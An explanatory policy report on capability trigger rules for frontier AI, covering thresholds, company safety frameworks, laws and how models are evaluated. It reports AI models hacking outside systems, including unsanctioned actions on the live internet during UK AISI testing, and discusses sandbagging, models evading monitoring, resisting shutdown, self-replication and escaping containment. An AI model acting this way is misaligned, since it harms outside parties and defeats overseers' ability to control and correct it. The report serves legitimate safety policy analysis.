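# Mandatory safeguards when AI developers discover dangerous capabilities: triggers, required responses and precedents

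## What a capability trigger rule is and where the idea came from

A capability trigger rule makes a developer's duties depend on what its AI model turns out to be able to do. Under a simple rule, for example, if tests show that a model can break into a company's computer network and carry out an attack there unaided, the developer may not release it until stated protections are in place. The restriction would not apply to the developer's less capable models, which is much of the appeal. Many large AI companies have published policies that contain such rules, and since 2025 lawmakers in several places have begun to turn parts of these policies into legal duties.

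The rules concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Companies need to be able to check whether a law applies before they have tested anything, so lawmakers usually set the threshold by the amount of computation used in training, often together with the developer's revenue. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), and an American executive order of 2023, which the next administration revoked, set its reporting threshold at 10²⁶, as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) recounts. Computation is only a proxy for ability, so finding out whether a model can break into a network, for example, requires a capability evaluation, a test in which testers try to get the model's best performance. They do this because a model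 that fails a task may succeed with a better prompt, some further training or extra software tools.

Offensive cyber capability is a model's ability to find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems, either alone or by helping a human attacker. Autonomous replication is a model's ability to copy itself to other machines, obtain money or computing power, and keep running without human help. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, described the worry about replication in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), when it was named ARC Evals. It imagined a computer worm that could trick people as well as exploit software flaws, might grow to millions of copies, and could be impractical to shut down if even a few people supported it.

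The safeguards in such rules mostly fall into two groups. Some control how the model is used, by training it to refuse certain requests, monitoring what users ask for, or limiting who gets access. Others protect the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because anyone who steals them can run the model privately and train the refusals away. If the safeguards are not ready, the rule imposes a hold, which can stop or restrict training, release or internal deployment (the use of a model inside the company that built it). Under a rule that covers only release, the developer could still run the model on its own systems for months. METR said in 2023 that a developer that could not keep a model from helping with biological weapons would have to refrain from deploying it, even internally.

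### The parts of a complete rule

The network-attack rule above would be hard for a regulator to apply. Its trigger is vague, so it is unclear whether a model that gets into one badly defended test network in ten attempts would meet it. No one is assigned to make the finding. The phrase "stated protections" does not specify the required response, the hold covers only release, and it is unclear who decides when the protections are good enough to end the hold. A complete rule specifies five things: the trigger, who makes the finding, the required response, the deadline or hold, and the condition for lifting the hold.

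Companies' own policies can easily omit one of these elements. In 2024 Google DeepMind had thresholds and a menu of protections but had not yet matched one to the other, leaving the choice to case-by-case judgement, according to Holden Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024). The finding that a model has crossed a threshold can be difficult for outsiders to verify because companies often rely on internal, proprietary tests, as *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) reports. METR's 2023 checklist for a good policy (limits, protections, evaluation, response and accountability) included a point that a drafter could easily miss: the policy itself needs protection against rushed or opaque changes. Without it, a company can rewrite a trigger just before a model reaches it.

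G42, a technology group in the United Arab Emirates, has one of the more complete rules, which *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes at length. G42's thresholds for biological threats and offensive cybersecurity each require level 2 of its deployment safeguards and level 2 of its security measures, and the company must have both in place before a model reaches the threshold. If it cannot achieve the deployment level, it must restrict deployment. If it cannot achieve the security level, it must pause further development of the model's capabilities. This difference is sensible because weak control over users causes harm once the model has users, whereas a thief can steal the weights of an unreleased model. The rule implies that G42 can lift the restriction or pause once it reaches the missing level. G42 also commits to defining a higher threshold once a model reaches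 the current one, without which a rule of this kind would set no new requirements as models improve.

### Where the idea came from

Anthropic adopted the first company policy of this type, its Responsible Scaling Policy, on 19 September 2023. Perhaps the policy's most notable aspect, according to Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, was a commitment to pause scaling (building more capable models) or delay deployment whenever its models' abilities exceeded the company's capacity to follow the matching safety procedures. METR published its general account of such policies a week later. Its staff hoped to win over both people who wanted a moratorium on AI development and people who thought it too early to worry, because accurate tests would halt development where dangerous abilities appeared and let it continue where they did not. METR also expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient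 to contain the risks. A month later, after readers worried that it might seem to be offering such policies in place of regulation, METR edited the passage to make clear that it was not.

Some critics thought the whole approach too weak. *Taking control* (2023), a submission to the UK's AI Safety Summit that November, argued that *responsible scaling* and similar promises would let companies keep racing. It called instead for developers to provide affirmative evidence of safety. The disagreement is about what happens when a test is inconclusive. A trigger rule lets work continue because no dangerous capability has been found, while a requirement of affirmative evidence stops work until the developer can show that the model is safe.

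In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) called for policies that take effect automatically when AI reaches certain capability milestones and relax if progress slows. They asked companies to lay out "if-then" commitments until regulation was complete. They also argued that evaluations can sometimes demonstrate a dangerous capability but can never reliably rule one out, so they put the burden of proof on developers, who would have to make a safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use). They wanted governments to be ready to license exceptionally capable systems and to halt their development.

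The idea became an international promise in May 2024, when sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. The signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and China's Zhipu.ai. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text, in which each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. The framework had to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate mitigation, explain how the company would keep risks below them, and describe what it would do if a model reached them. The companies also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no mitigation could keep the risk below the threshold.

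The Seoul text asked for three of the five parts of a complete rule, namely a trigger, a response and a hold. Each company could choose its own trigger, based on capabilities, estimates of risk, existing safeguards or the setting in which people would use the model. Outside evaluators and home governments were to have a say "as appropriate", but nobody was given the power to enforce the commitments. In the UK Government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), Yoshua Bengio welcomed the promise to halt and added that regulatory measures would obviously have to accompany it. At the same summit, 27 countries agreed to develop shared risk thresholds, according to the UK Government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. Two years later, Anterola and colleagues found that companies' thresholds still differed substantially and had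 no common minimum.

In a September 2024 Carnegie Endowment paper, Karnofsky, who had worked with METR on the original idea, gave the if-then commitment its usual form: "If an AI model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place." If necessary, the developer delays deployment or development until they are. His example is a model that could advise a malicious person on building a chemical or biological weapon. He imagines someone with a college education but no deep expertise, who has perhaps $50,000 and six months. He suggests that the trigger might be a better than 10 per cent chance of that person producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. A developer could deploy such a model only if a determined user would reliably fail to get the advice, and could keep it at all only if terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain the weights.

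His main argument is that people can agree on such a rule without agreeing on when, or whether, the danger will arrive. Those who expect it soon would also expect protections soon, while those who doubt it would expect companies to do little more than run the tests. A commitment also gives a company a target to plan for, since stronger security takes time and staff to build. But Karnofsky did not expect voluntary promises to stop companies from racing toward large commercial opportunities, and he thought the approach was poorly suited to harms that build up through many small incidents. Incomplete enforcement could also put careful developers behind careless ones. He therefore allowed a company to stop complying if a rival outside the system came close to building a more capable model. METR had proposed a similar escape clause in 2023, but it required a company invoking the clause to tell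 its employees, its board and the authorities that its scaling was no longer safe.

### How common such commitments are

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence that over 100 experts helped to prepare, provides the current reference definition. It describes if-then commitments as conditional protocols that require particular responses when a model reaches a capability threshold the developer has set beforehand (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026). According to the report, twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025.

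Not every framework contains a complete trigger rule, however. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve company policies as they stood that December. Nine contained capability thresholds, nine gave conditions for halting deployment and eight gave conditions for halting development. Going by METR's lists, only six contained all three: those of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, G42, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Naver's policy had a condition for halting deployment but no capability threshold in METR's sense, and Amazon's had thresholds but no condition for halting development.

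There is some evidence that the commitments change behaviour. In 2025, several developers announced that a new model had set off an early warning, or that they could not rule out its having crossed a threshold, and they applied stronger safeguards as a precaution. It is much harder to say whether companies comply in general because, as Bengio and colleagues point out in the 2026 report, there are few external assessments and no standardised audits. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites a study of earlier voluntary promises, which found that companies were best at keeping those on marking AI-generated content and worst at keeping those on securing model weights. This is a problem for trigger rules, many of which depend on secure weights.

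### Four degrees of obligation

How firmly a rule binds a developer depends largely on who wrote it and who can change it. It helps to distinguish four degrees of obligation: a voluntary policy, a legal duty to publish and follow one's own policy, a legal duty to meet standards set by the state, and a state power to order a developer to stop.

A voluntary policy lasts only as long as the company wants it to. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) credits the leading laboratories with investing more in safety than any law required, but stresses that they revise their commitments unilaterally and that when one weakens its standards, the others have a market incentive to follow. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate, citing collective action problems, as an updated version of *Frontier Safety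 Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) notes. METR and Karnofsky had tried to handle this difficulty with escape clauses, but a company acting alone probably cannot solve it.

Developers that are legally required to publish and follow their own safety policies are no longer free to ignore them. California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. The developer still chooses what the framework contains, including the thresholds. Anterola and colleagues found, for instance, that the February 2026 version of Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold, although the company continued to run cyber evaluations. A law that only requires a company to follow its own policy would not require it to add one.

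When the law requires developers to meet standards set by the state, a public authority decides which capabilities matter or which protections are enough. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act, does this only in part. Signatories must define measurable, capability-based tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached, but they draw the tiers themselves. Anterola and colleagues would set a common minimum and a shared way of measuring it, while leaving companies free to be stricter. The argument against doing this early is that the tests are immature. Karnofsky thought in 2024 that it was probably too soon for lawmakers to prescribe particular commitments. He expected regulation to follow once companies had found out which ones were practical, conceivably within about two years. Laws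 did arrive roughly on that schedule, but they have mostly adopted the frameworks and left the thresholds to the companies.

A state power to order a stop works differently. A government can use it against a particular model even if the developer has broken no rule and the law sets no capability threshold. *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how the US government used an export control directive on 12 June 2026 to block people who were not US citizens from two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. That same month, the administration had settled on a voluntary arrangement for testing models before release. American state legislators have moved away from shutdown provisions. California's 2024 bill SB 1047, which the governor vetoed, included duties concerning the full shutdown of a model. CSIS found no such provision in the newer bills from California,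 Illinois, Michigan and New York.

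## Choosing what sets off the duty

A company or legislature that writes a capability trigger rule must decide which fact brings the duty into force. The main candidates are the amount of computation used in training, a capability that testers have measured, an estimate of the risk of a stated harm, and an incident or observed behaviour. These triggers often operate together. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company slowed its training that summer because its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and because early tests suggested that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the company's highest level of cyber capability.

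### Four kinds of trigger

A compute trigger can take effect before any testing and leaves little room for dispute. However, compute becomes a worse proxy for capability over time. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version of the company's safety policy, notes that advances in reasoning can unlock new capabilities with less training than before. A fixed compute threshold will therefore miss a growing number of capable models. A developer could also deliberately stay under the threshold by training a small model to imitate a large one (distillation) or by giving a modest model better software tools.

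Compute is more useful for deciding who must run tests than for deciding who must add safeguards. OpenAI treats these decisions separately. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet Californian and European legal requirements, covers the models that those laws define partly by compute. Its Preparedness Framework does not depend on legal compute thresholds.

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that developers commit to common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone (quoted in Asianet Newsable's *After Blockbuster Anthropic IPO, OpenAI Wants AI Rivals To Agree On Development*). Perplexity, which falls somewhere between compute and capability, measures how well a model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. A model that always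 gave the correct next token a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8, and a better predictor would have a lower figure. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, took up Pachocki's idea on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. The first threshold would concern whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

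A developer can measure perplexity during the first stage of training, before the model has learned to use tools, so it could serve as an early trigger. But the result depends on the text that testers choose, so companies would have to agree on a test text and keep it out of their training data. Later training can also make a model much better at hacking without making it better at predicting text. A regulator might therefore be able to use perplexity to judge whether a model is generally more capable than its predecessors, but not to determine what the model could be used to attack.

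A capability trigger depends on direct tests of the ability people fear, so it can catch a dangerous model before anyone outside the company uses it. But it misses abilities that nobody thought to test or that testers failed to bring out, so OpenAI treats any one round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do. A company that wants to avoid the duty can test half-heartedly, and the model may sandbag, meaning it performs worse on a test than in real conditions.

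The tests also become outdated quickly. In one capture-the-flag exercise, where a model must break into a prepared system and find hidden text, GPT-5 scored 27 per cent in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76 per cent that November, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). A threshold of 50 per cent set in August would have been crossed within about three months. OpenAI responded by planning as if each new model could reach its High level.

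Besides a model's abilities, an estimate of risk can include how well the safeguards work, who will use the model, and whether it tends to act against instructions. A risk trigger can therefore apply to a moderately capable model with weak safeguards, which a capability trigger might miss. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), for example, includes an estimate of the risk from misalignment, where a model pursues aims that its developer did not intend. Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, and that the company would probably mitigate several other kinds of catastrophic harm. It also concedes that hidden abilities might be stronger than it believes, that they might change suddenly with scale, and that models might recognise tests more often than it thinks.

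This kind of trigger is probably the easiest to game, since the company picks the assumptions and outsiders have no simple measurement to check the result against. According to the blogger Zvi in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR questioned the method of Anthropic's risk report even though it agreed that the risk was low. The trigger also depends on which harms the company counts. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. In the company's legal compliance framework, the figures are more than 50 deaths or $1 billion. This sort of definition hardly goes out of date, but the company has to redo the estimate for every model.

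If the estimate counts only the risk that a new model adds, the trigger gets weaker each time a careless competitor releases a dangerous model, because the next model then adds less risk. OpenAI allows itself to adjust its safeguards in this situation, but only if it announces the change, judges that overall risk will not meaningfully rise, and stays more protective than the competitor. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants a risk trigger that takes effect much earlier. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety* reports that Amodei proposed that companies assess alignment, monitoring and security risks before they begin training or internal deployment.

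An incident trigger does not depend on a forecast, and it can catch behaviour that no test designer anticipated. However, the harm may already have happened by then, and the trigger works only if somebody notices the incident. Before the Hugging Face incident, for example, OpenAI did not monitor every run in which its models used tools.

OpenAI has since built a smaller version of the same trigger that responds to suspicious behaviour before it becomes an incident. Automated detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass possible problems to more sophisticated monitors. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. If the alert concerns a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the safety, security and research teams have 30 minutes to show conclusively that it is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. A rule like this should remain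 useful after today's capability tests are obsolete, because unauthorised access will still be a warning sign.

Companies can still argue about what an incident means. Anthropic told Congress in a letter that cases of Claude hacking outsiders were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals". Nathan Calvin, a critic whom Zvi quotes, objected to the letter, which Anthropic later walked back. If a law applied only to misaligned behaviour, a developer could avoid the duty by attributing the incident to another cause. An observable trigger, such as a model entering an outside system without permission, would be safer.

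This suggests that legislators should use compute to decide which companies must test, and make measured capability the main trigger for safeguards, with incidents as a second trigger for dangers the tests miss. Risk estimates are more useful afterwards, for judging whether the safeguards are good enough.

### The thresholds in company frameworks

OpenAI's framework has two levels of capability. A High capability significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm. A Critical capability creates a meaningful risk of a new kind of threat with no ready precedent. OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026 that it would change the framework to bring its newer safeguards together and better reflect future models, but it does not appear to have finished. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, describes a framework to codify the company's training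 practices as still in progress. On 5 November, OpenAI rated a new model, GPT-6 Cyber, as Critical under its safety framework, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published two weeks later, describes new safety cases and reviews but does not announce a new set of thresholds.

The April 2025 wording therefore seems to remain in force, even though OpenAI wrote there that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. Astra reached Critical before that update, as OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* on 1 September.

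Anthropic has changed its thresholds more often. In 2025 it had two levels for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, CBRN-3 and CBRN-4. It now uses CB-1 for known chemical and biological weapons and CB-2 for novel ones. The August 2026 risk report records an update to the threshold for novel weapons and a new threshold for the automation of AI research. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the research threshold concerns AI-assisted research doubling the pace at which AI capabilities improve.

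Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. It identifies the main ways a model could cause severe harm and defines each level as the minimum abilities a model would need to cause harm in one of those ways. Meta starts from threat scenarios that could end in catastrophe and assesses how far a model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry one out. The table gives both policies as METR recorded them in December 2025.

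| | OpenAI (April 2025) | Anthropic (2025–2026) | Google DeepMind (version 3.0) | Meta (as of December 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cyber** | **High:** removes bottlenecks to scaling attacks, by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets" or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities. **Critical:** develops working exploits for unknown flaws "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or devises and executes novel attacks on hardened targets from a high-level goal | No threshold in the February 2026 policy | Cyber is one of the domains with a capability level | **Critical:** uniquely enables a catastrophic cyber scenario |
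| **Autonomous replication** | No threshold; a research category | No separate threshold; the 2026 risk report treats autonomy under misalignment | No separate threshold; a set of levels covers misalignment | Not among the risks covered |
| **AI research automation** | **High:** equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineering assistant, against a 2024 baseline. **Critical:** a superhuman research agent, or a new model generation in one-fifth of the 2024 time, sustained for several months | AI-assisted research doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve | A set of levels covers machine-learning research | Not among the risks covered |
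| **Chemical and biological weapons** | **High:** gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known threats. **Critical:** enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or completes the engineering or synthesis of a biological threat without human intervention | **2025 wording:** CBRN-3, significantly helps people with basic technical backgrounds to create or obtain weapons and deploy them; CBRN-4, substantially improves a moderately resourced state's programme. **Now:** CB-1 for known weapons, CB-2 for novel ones | Gives actors with low to medium resources enough help to add expected harm "at severe scale" | **Critical:** uniquely enables a scenario, such as small cells of low- or moderate-skill actors succeeding at complex laboratory work |

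### Why one model can cross one line and not another

OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and DeepMind could agree on every test result for a model and still reach different conclusions about it. Suppose a model can guide a novice through producing a known biological agent but cannot help with releasing it. It would meet OpenAI's High threshold, which requires only that the model help a novice create the threat. Anthropic's 2025 wording also requires help with deploying the weapon, so on a strict reading the model would not meet it. Meta would ask whether the model uniquely enabled one of its scenarios, and DeepMind would ask how much expected harm the help added.

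Thresholds differ largely in how many steps of an attack the model has to supply. If an attack has five difficult steps and the model supplies four, a threshold that requires all five has not been met, although the attacker is clearly much closer to succeeding. Help with a single step might meet a threshold that requires only "meaningful" help. A better rule would be to test whether a specified attacker could complete the attack using the model and whatever else they could obtain. The fifth step would then count in the developer's favour only if the attacker could not get past it some other way.

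Companies also compare their models with different baselines. OpenAI compares the help a novice gets from the model with what 2021 tools could provide, while DeepMind uses a baseline without generative AI. Meta's test of unique enablement makes it easier for a developer to argue that people could already get similar help elsewhere. A model could then fall below the threshold because rivals had released equally dangerous ones. OpenAI's fixed date avoids this, although comparing models with 2021 tools will eventually look odd.

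For cyberattacks, one developer may have a threshold where another has none. OpenAI judged that GPT-5.6 Sol fell short of its Critical threshold, even though the model had identified bugs in the Chromium and Firefox browsers, because it was better at helping people find and fix flaws than at reliably carrying out attacks end to end. Astra did cross the Critical threshold. Anthropic's February 2026 policy had no such threshold, so an identical model would not have crossed one under that policy.

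Anthropic's research threshold is a doubling of the pace of progress. OpenAI's Critical threshold can be reached in two ways. One is a roughly fivefold speed-up over 2024, sustained for several months. OpenAI calls this a lagging indicator, which is accurate because research would have been accelerating for months before the indicator was met. The other, a superhuman research agent, is meant to give earlier notice. If AI made research three times as fast, it would pass Anthropic's threshold but not meet OpenAI's lagging indicator.

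It also matters whether the trigger applies to a model or to the whole company. On 10 November 2026, Anthropic reported in a stock-market filing that it had met its research threshold, as Zinner describes. It based this finding on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models rather than on what it had seen in current models. A day earlier, it had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that this model did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. Both statements can be true, as Zinner points out. But if a law attached safeguards to "a model that meets the threshold", the company-wide finding might not set off any duty.

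### What happened to autonomous replication

Autonomous replication was one of the original reasons for having capability triggers. Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, made early signs of it a trigger for stronger safeguards. In October 2024 Anthropic turned that threshold into a checkpoint, which meant a model reaching it would undergo further testing but would not automatically need stronger safeguards. By 2025 the binding autonomy threshold in Anthropic's policy concerned AI research instead.

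OpenAI followed a similar path. Its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), published that December, treated replication as part of a broader category called Model Autonomy. In April 2025 OpenAI split this category into three. AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up AI research, became a tracked category with binding thresholds. Autonomous replication and adaptation became a research category, as did long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without direction.

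OpenAI tracks a capability only if the danger is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with existing tools, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. It said the threat models for replication and long-range autonomy (accounts of how they would lead to severe harm) were not yet mature enough for that level of scrutiny. But it considered self-improvement a distinct risk, because a rapid acceleration in AI capabilities would be hard to follow and might be impossible to reverse. Zvi complained in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that the company was downgrading and excluding key risk areas.

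OpenAI's reasoning has some merit. The harm from a copy of a model on a rented server depends on what the copy does next, and if it spreads by hacking, the cyber thresholds may already apply. But OpenAI's definition of replication is so narrow that it would be hard to meet. The model must be able to survive, replicate, resist shutdown, acquire resources to maintain and expand its operations, and commit illegal activities. Together these must amount to severe harm, without using capabilities from the tracked categories. A model that could do everything except acquire its own resources would not qualify.

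The response is also weak. OpenAI lists one potential response to a model with this ability, converting replication into a tracked category. The entry doesn't require the company to contain the model in the meantime. The largest gap is for a model that spreads without advanced hacking, for example by renting computers with money it earned or tricked people into giving it. METR's 2023 concern that a few human supporters could make such a model impractical to shut down would still apply.

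Replication has partly returned in OpenAI's 2026 compliance framework. The framework has three tiers for loss of control, which means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The highest tier covers systems that outperform the best human experts and can evade monitoring, such as a model that "can acquire resources and expand capacity against active countermeasures". But OpenAI does not mention self-copying there, and it describes the tiers as exploratory except where they concern self-improvement.

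Few other companies have an explicit threshold. Of the twelve policies that METR compared in December 2025, only Magic's names autonomous replication among its threat models. Magic, which develops coding models, gives illustrative levels that would require strong protections and promises detailed tests before it deploys frontier coding models. Microsoft's policy covers advanced autonomy, and those of Naver and xAI cover loss of control. These broader terms might include replication, but a company could satisfy them without testing for it.

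Some of the concern has moved from capability thresholds to containment. OpenAI now has teams of its strongest models try to reach the live internet, escape their security boundaries and communicate with agents they are isolated from. A model would need some of these abilities to replicate. The tests are useful, but they mainly show whether a particular containment setup holds and do not establish whether a model that escaped could support itself.

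A drafter could set a binding threshold well below OpenAI's definition. For example, the duty might begin when a model, in a controlled test, gains access to another computer, copies itself there and keeps running without help. This threshold would not depend on how much harm the copy might eventually do, which OpenAI considered too immature to assess. It would probably catch some models that pose little danger, so the first duty should be stronger containment and further testing rather than an automatic halt.

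### Precise or broad wording

A precise threshold has the advantage that everyone can tell in advance what it means. If the duty begins at a fixed score on a named test, a company can budget for the safeguards and an inspector can repeat the measurement. Magic and xAI rely heavily on numerical benchmarks, unlike most of the other companies METR examined. But a company can train its model for a known test, or stop just below the score that triggers the duty. A carefully chosen number can also soon stop being useful, as the rise from 27 to 76 per cent in three months shows.

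A high score can also be a false alarm. OpenAI warns that some of its evaluations can help rule out a dangerous capability, but that passing them does not prove a model has it. A model might do well on prepared exercises and still fail against a defended network that staff are monitoring. A rule triggered by a score alone would therefore sometimes force a company to stop work on models that posed no serious threat.

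Broad wording avoids some of these problems. Microsoft prefers qualitative thresholds because they can be applied flexibly across different models and settings while risk assessment is still developing. A phrase such as OpenAI's "reasonably hardened targets" can keep its meaning as defences improve, and a developer cannot escape it through a low score on one benchmark. But reasonable people can disagree about what the phrase includes. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group weighs all the evidence and makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership makes the final decision. The claim that broad thresholds are harder to evade is therefore convincing only if someone other than the developer can interpret them.

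OpenAI's own procedure suggests a reasonable compromise. It describes each capability in words and then sets "indicative thresholds", which are scores on automated tests that suggest a model may have reached it. A law could do the same. The statute would specify the type of attacker, the target, the part of the attack that the model must make possible and the amount of human help allowed. An independent technical body would choose the tests and revise the scores, perhaps every few months. Once a model reached a score, the developer would have to treat it as having the capability unless it could show otherwise.

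This last part would make the trigger more cautious, and OpenAI has already used a version of it. On 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, and it paused internal work on the model that did not meet stricter security requirements. It confirmed the finding 25 days later. Under a rule that required confirmation first, that work could have continued during those 25 days. However, a significant number of Astra workloads were still paused on 18 August, and OpenAI reported that the new security standards had caused great cost and delays to its research. A legislator who adopts a "cannot rule out" trigger should expect developers to face similar costs and delays for some models that later turn out to be below the threshold.

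## Establishing that a model has crossed the line

Someone has to determine whether a particular model has met the trigger, however carefully legislators word it. Testers usually run the model on tasks that resemble the feared harm, estimate how often it could succeed, and compare the result with the threshold. Their choices can affect the finding as much as the wording of the threshold does.

### When testing takes place

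A developer can test a model during training, before staff start using it, before release, and at intervals afterwards. Until recently, outside evaluators usually saw only the final checkpoint (a copy of the model saved at one point in its training), shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) says that testing at that stage could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which studies whether models covertly work against their developers, also worries that a misaligned model could run itself inside the company without permission or tamper with the training of its successor. A rule that requires tests only shortly before release would miss both dangers.

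OpenAI was already monitoring all of Astra's work as an agent, including during training and evaluation, when it announced in August 2026 that it could not rule out Critical capability in the model. The monitors check the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts, and can prompt security staff to interrupt the model. This monitoring can give warning of a dangerous capability before anyone has scheduled a test, though it doesn't measure the model's full ability.

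Tests before release are often short. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, had access to two early versions of GPT-5.5 for eight days in April 2026. Results can also come out late. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reports that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, published alarming findings about GPT-6.2 Astra two weeks after OpenAI released the model. OpenAI replied that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the released model had stricter safeguards against high-risk cyber help. OpenAI may well have known the results before the public did. Still, a drafter should require a finding before release, because a rule that requires only a test would let the developer release the model while the testers were still writing up their results.

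Testing needs to continue after release because users find better prompts and build better tools. Later tests help little if the developer has published the weights, since it can't take them back. Tests can also be held on fixed dates rather than tied to releases, so that a company can't put them off by delaying a launch. In the pilot exercise behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models during the same four weeks.

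### Drawing out what the model can do

A capability evaluation should measure what a determined user, including a thief who has stolen the weights, could get out of the model. Testers therefore usually turn off the safeguards. For its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received a "railfree" version, the model's raw chain of thought and a guide to setting up the software that lets the model use tools. SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 without the filters that block dangerous biological content.

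The model also needs enough time and computation during testing. Evaluators commonly limit how much computation an agent may use, and AISI found that raising the limit changed the measured capability, the difficulty of the tasks that agents could solve, and how fast the field appeared to be advancing. In its most recent result, announced on 1 December 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra broke into AISI's hardest simulated network, Zero Energy, in all 12 attempts. The fastest attempt took 5 hours and 18 minutes, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, so with a five-hour limit AISI would have recorded all 12 as failures.

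AISI regards even these results as a lower bound, because better supporting software, a larger budget or a human guiding the model could improve them. A rule that only requires the developer to evaluate the model would let it choose the settings that produce the lowest score. A better rule would specify a minimum budget and number of attempts, and require the developer to give testers the strongest tools it has.

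But serious elicitation can be dangerous. AISI ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times across several models, and in 10 of those runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the live internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol with its cyber classifiers (filters that detect and block misuse) switched off. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. Since this happened even at a government testing institute, a law that requires every developer to test powerful models without safeguards should also set standards for containing them.

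### Stand-ins for the real harm

Testers can't attack a working hospital or release a pathogen, so they use proxy tasks. For cyberattacks, AISI has 95 narrow tasks in four tiers of difficulty, as well as simulated networks that require a long chain of successful steps. One network, The Last Ones, represents a small, weakly defended company and takes 32 steps to compromise. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts. Tech Jacks Solutions' *UK AISI Appraisal Finds Frontier AI Exceeds Autonomous Cybersecurity Benchmarks*, a secondary account, reports that by May its score was 6 of 10. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 scored 71.4 per cent on AISI's expert-level narrow tasks, against 68.6 per cent for Mythos Preview, but completed the network attack in only 2 of 10 attempts.

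Zero Energy is harder because AISI didn't plant a route for the attacker to find. It represents a company doing sensitive commercial research, with separate domains for corporate, management and research systems. The model starts with access to a computer that can reach the network, but without login details, and must obtain the scrambled form of the administrator's password for the research domain. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 attempts that ran to completion, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

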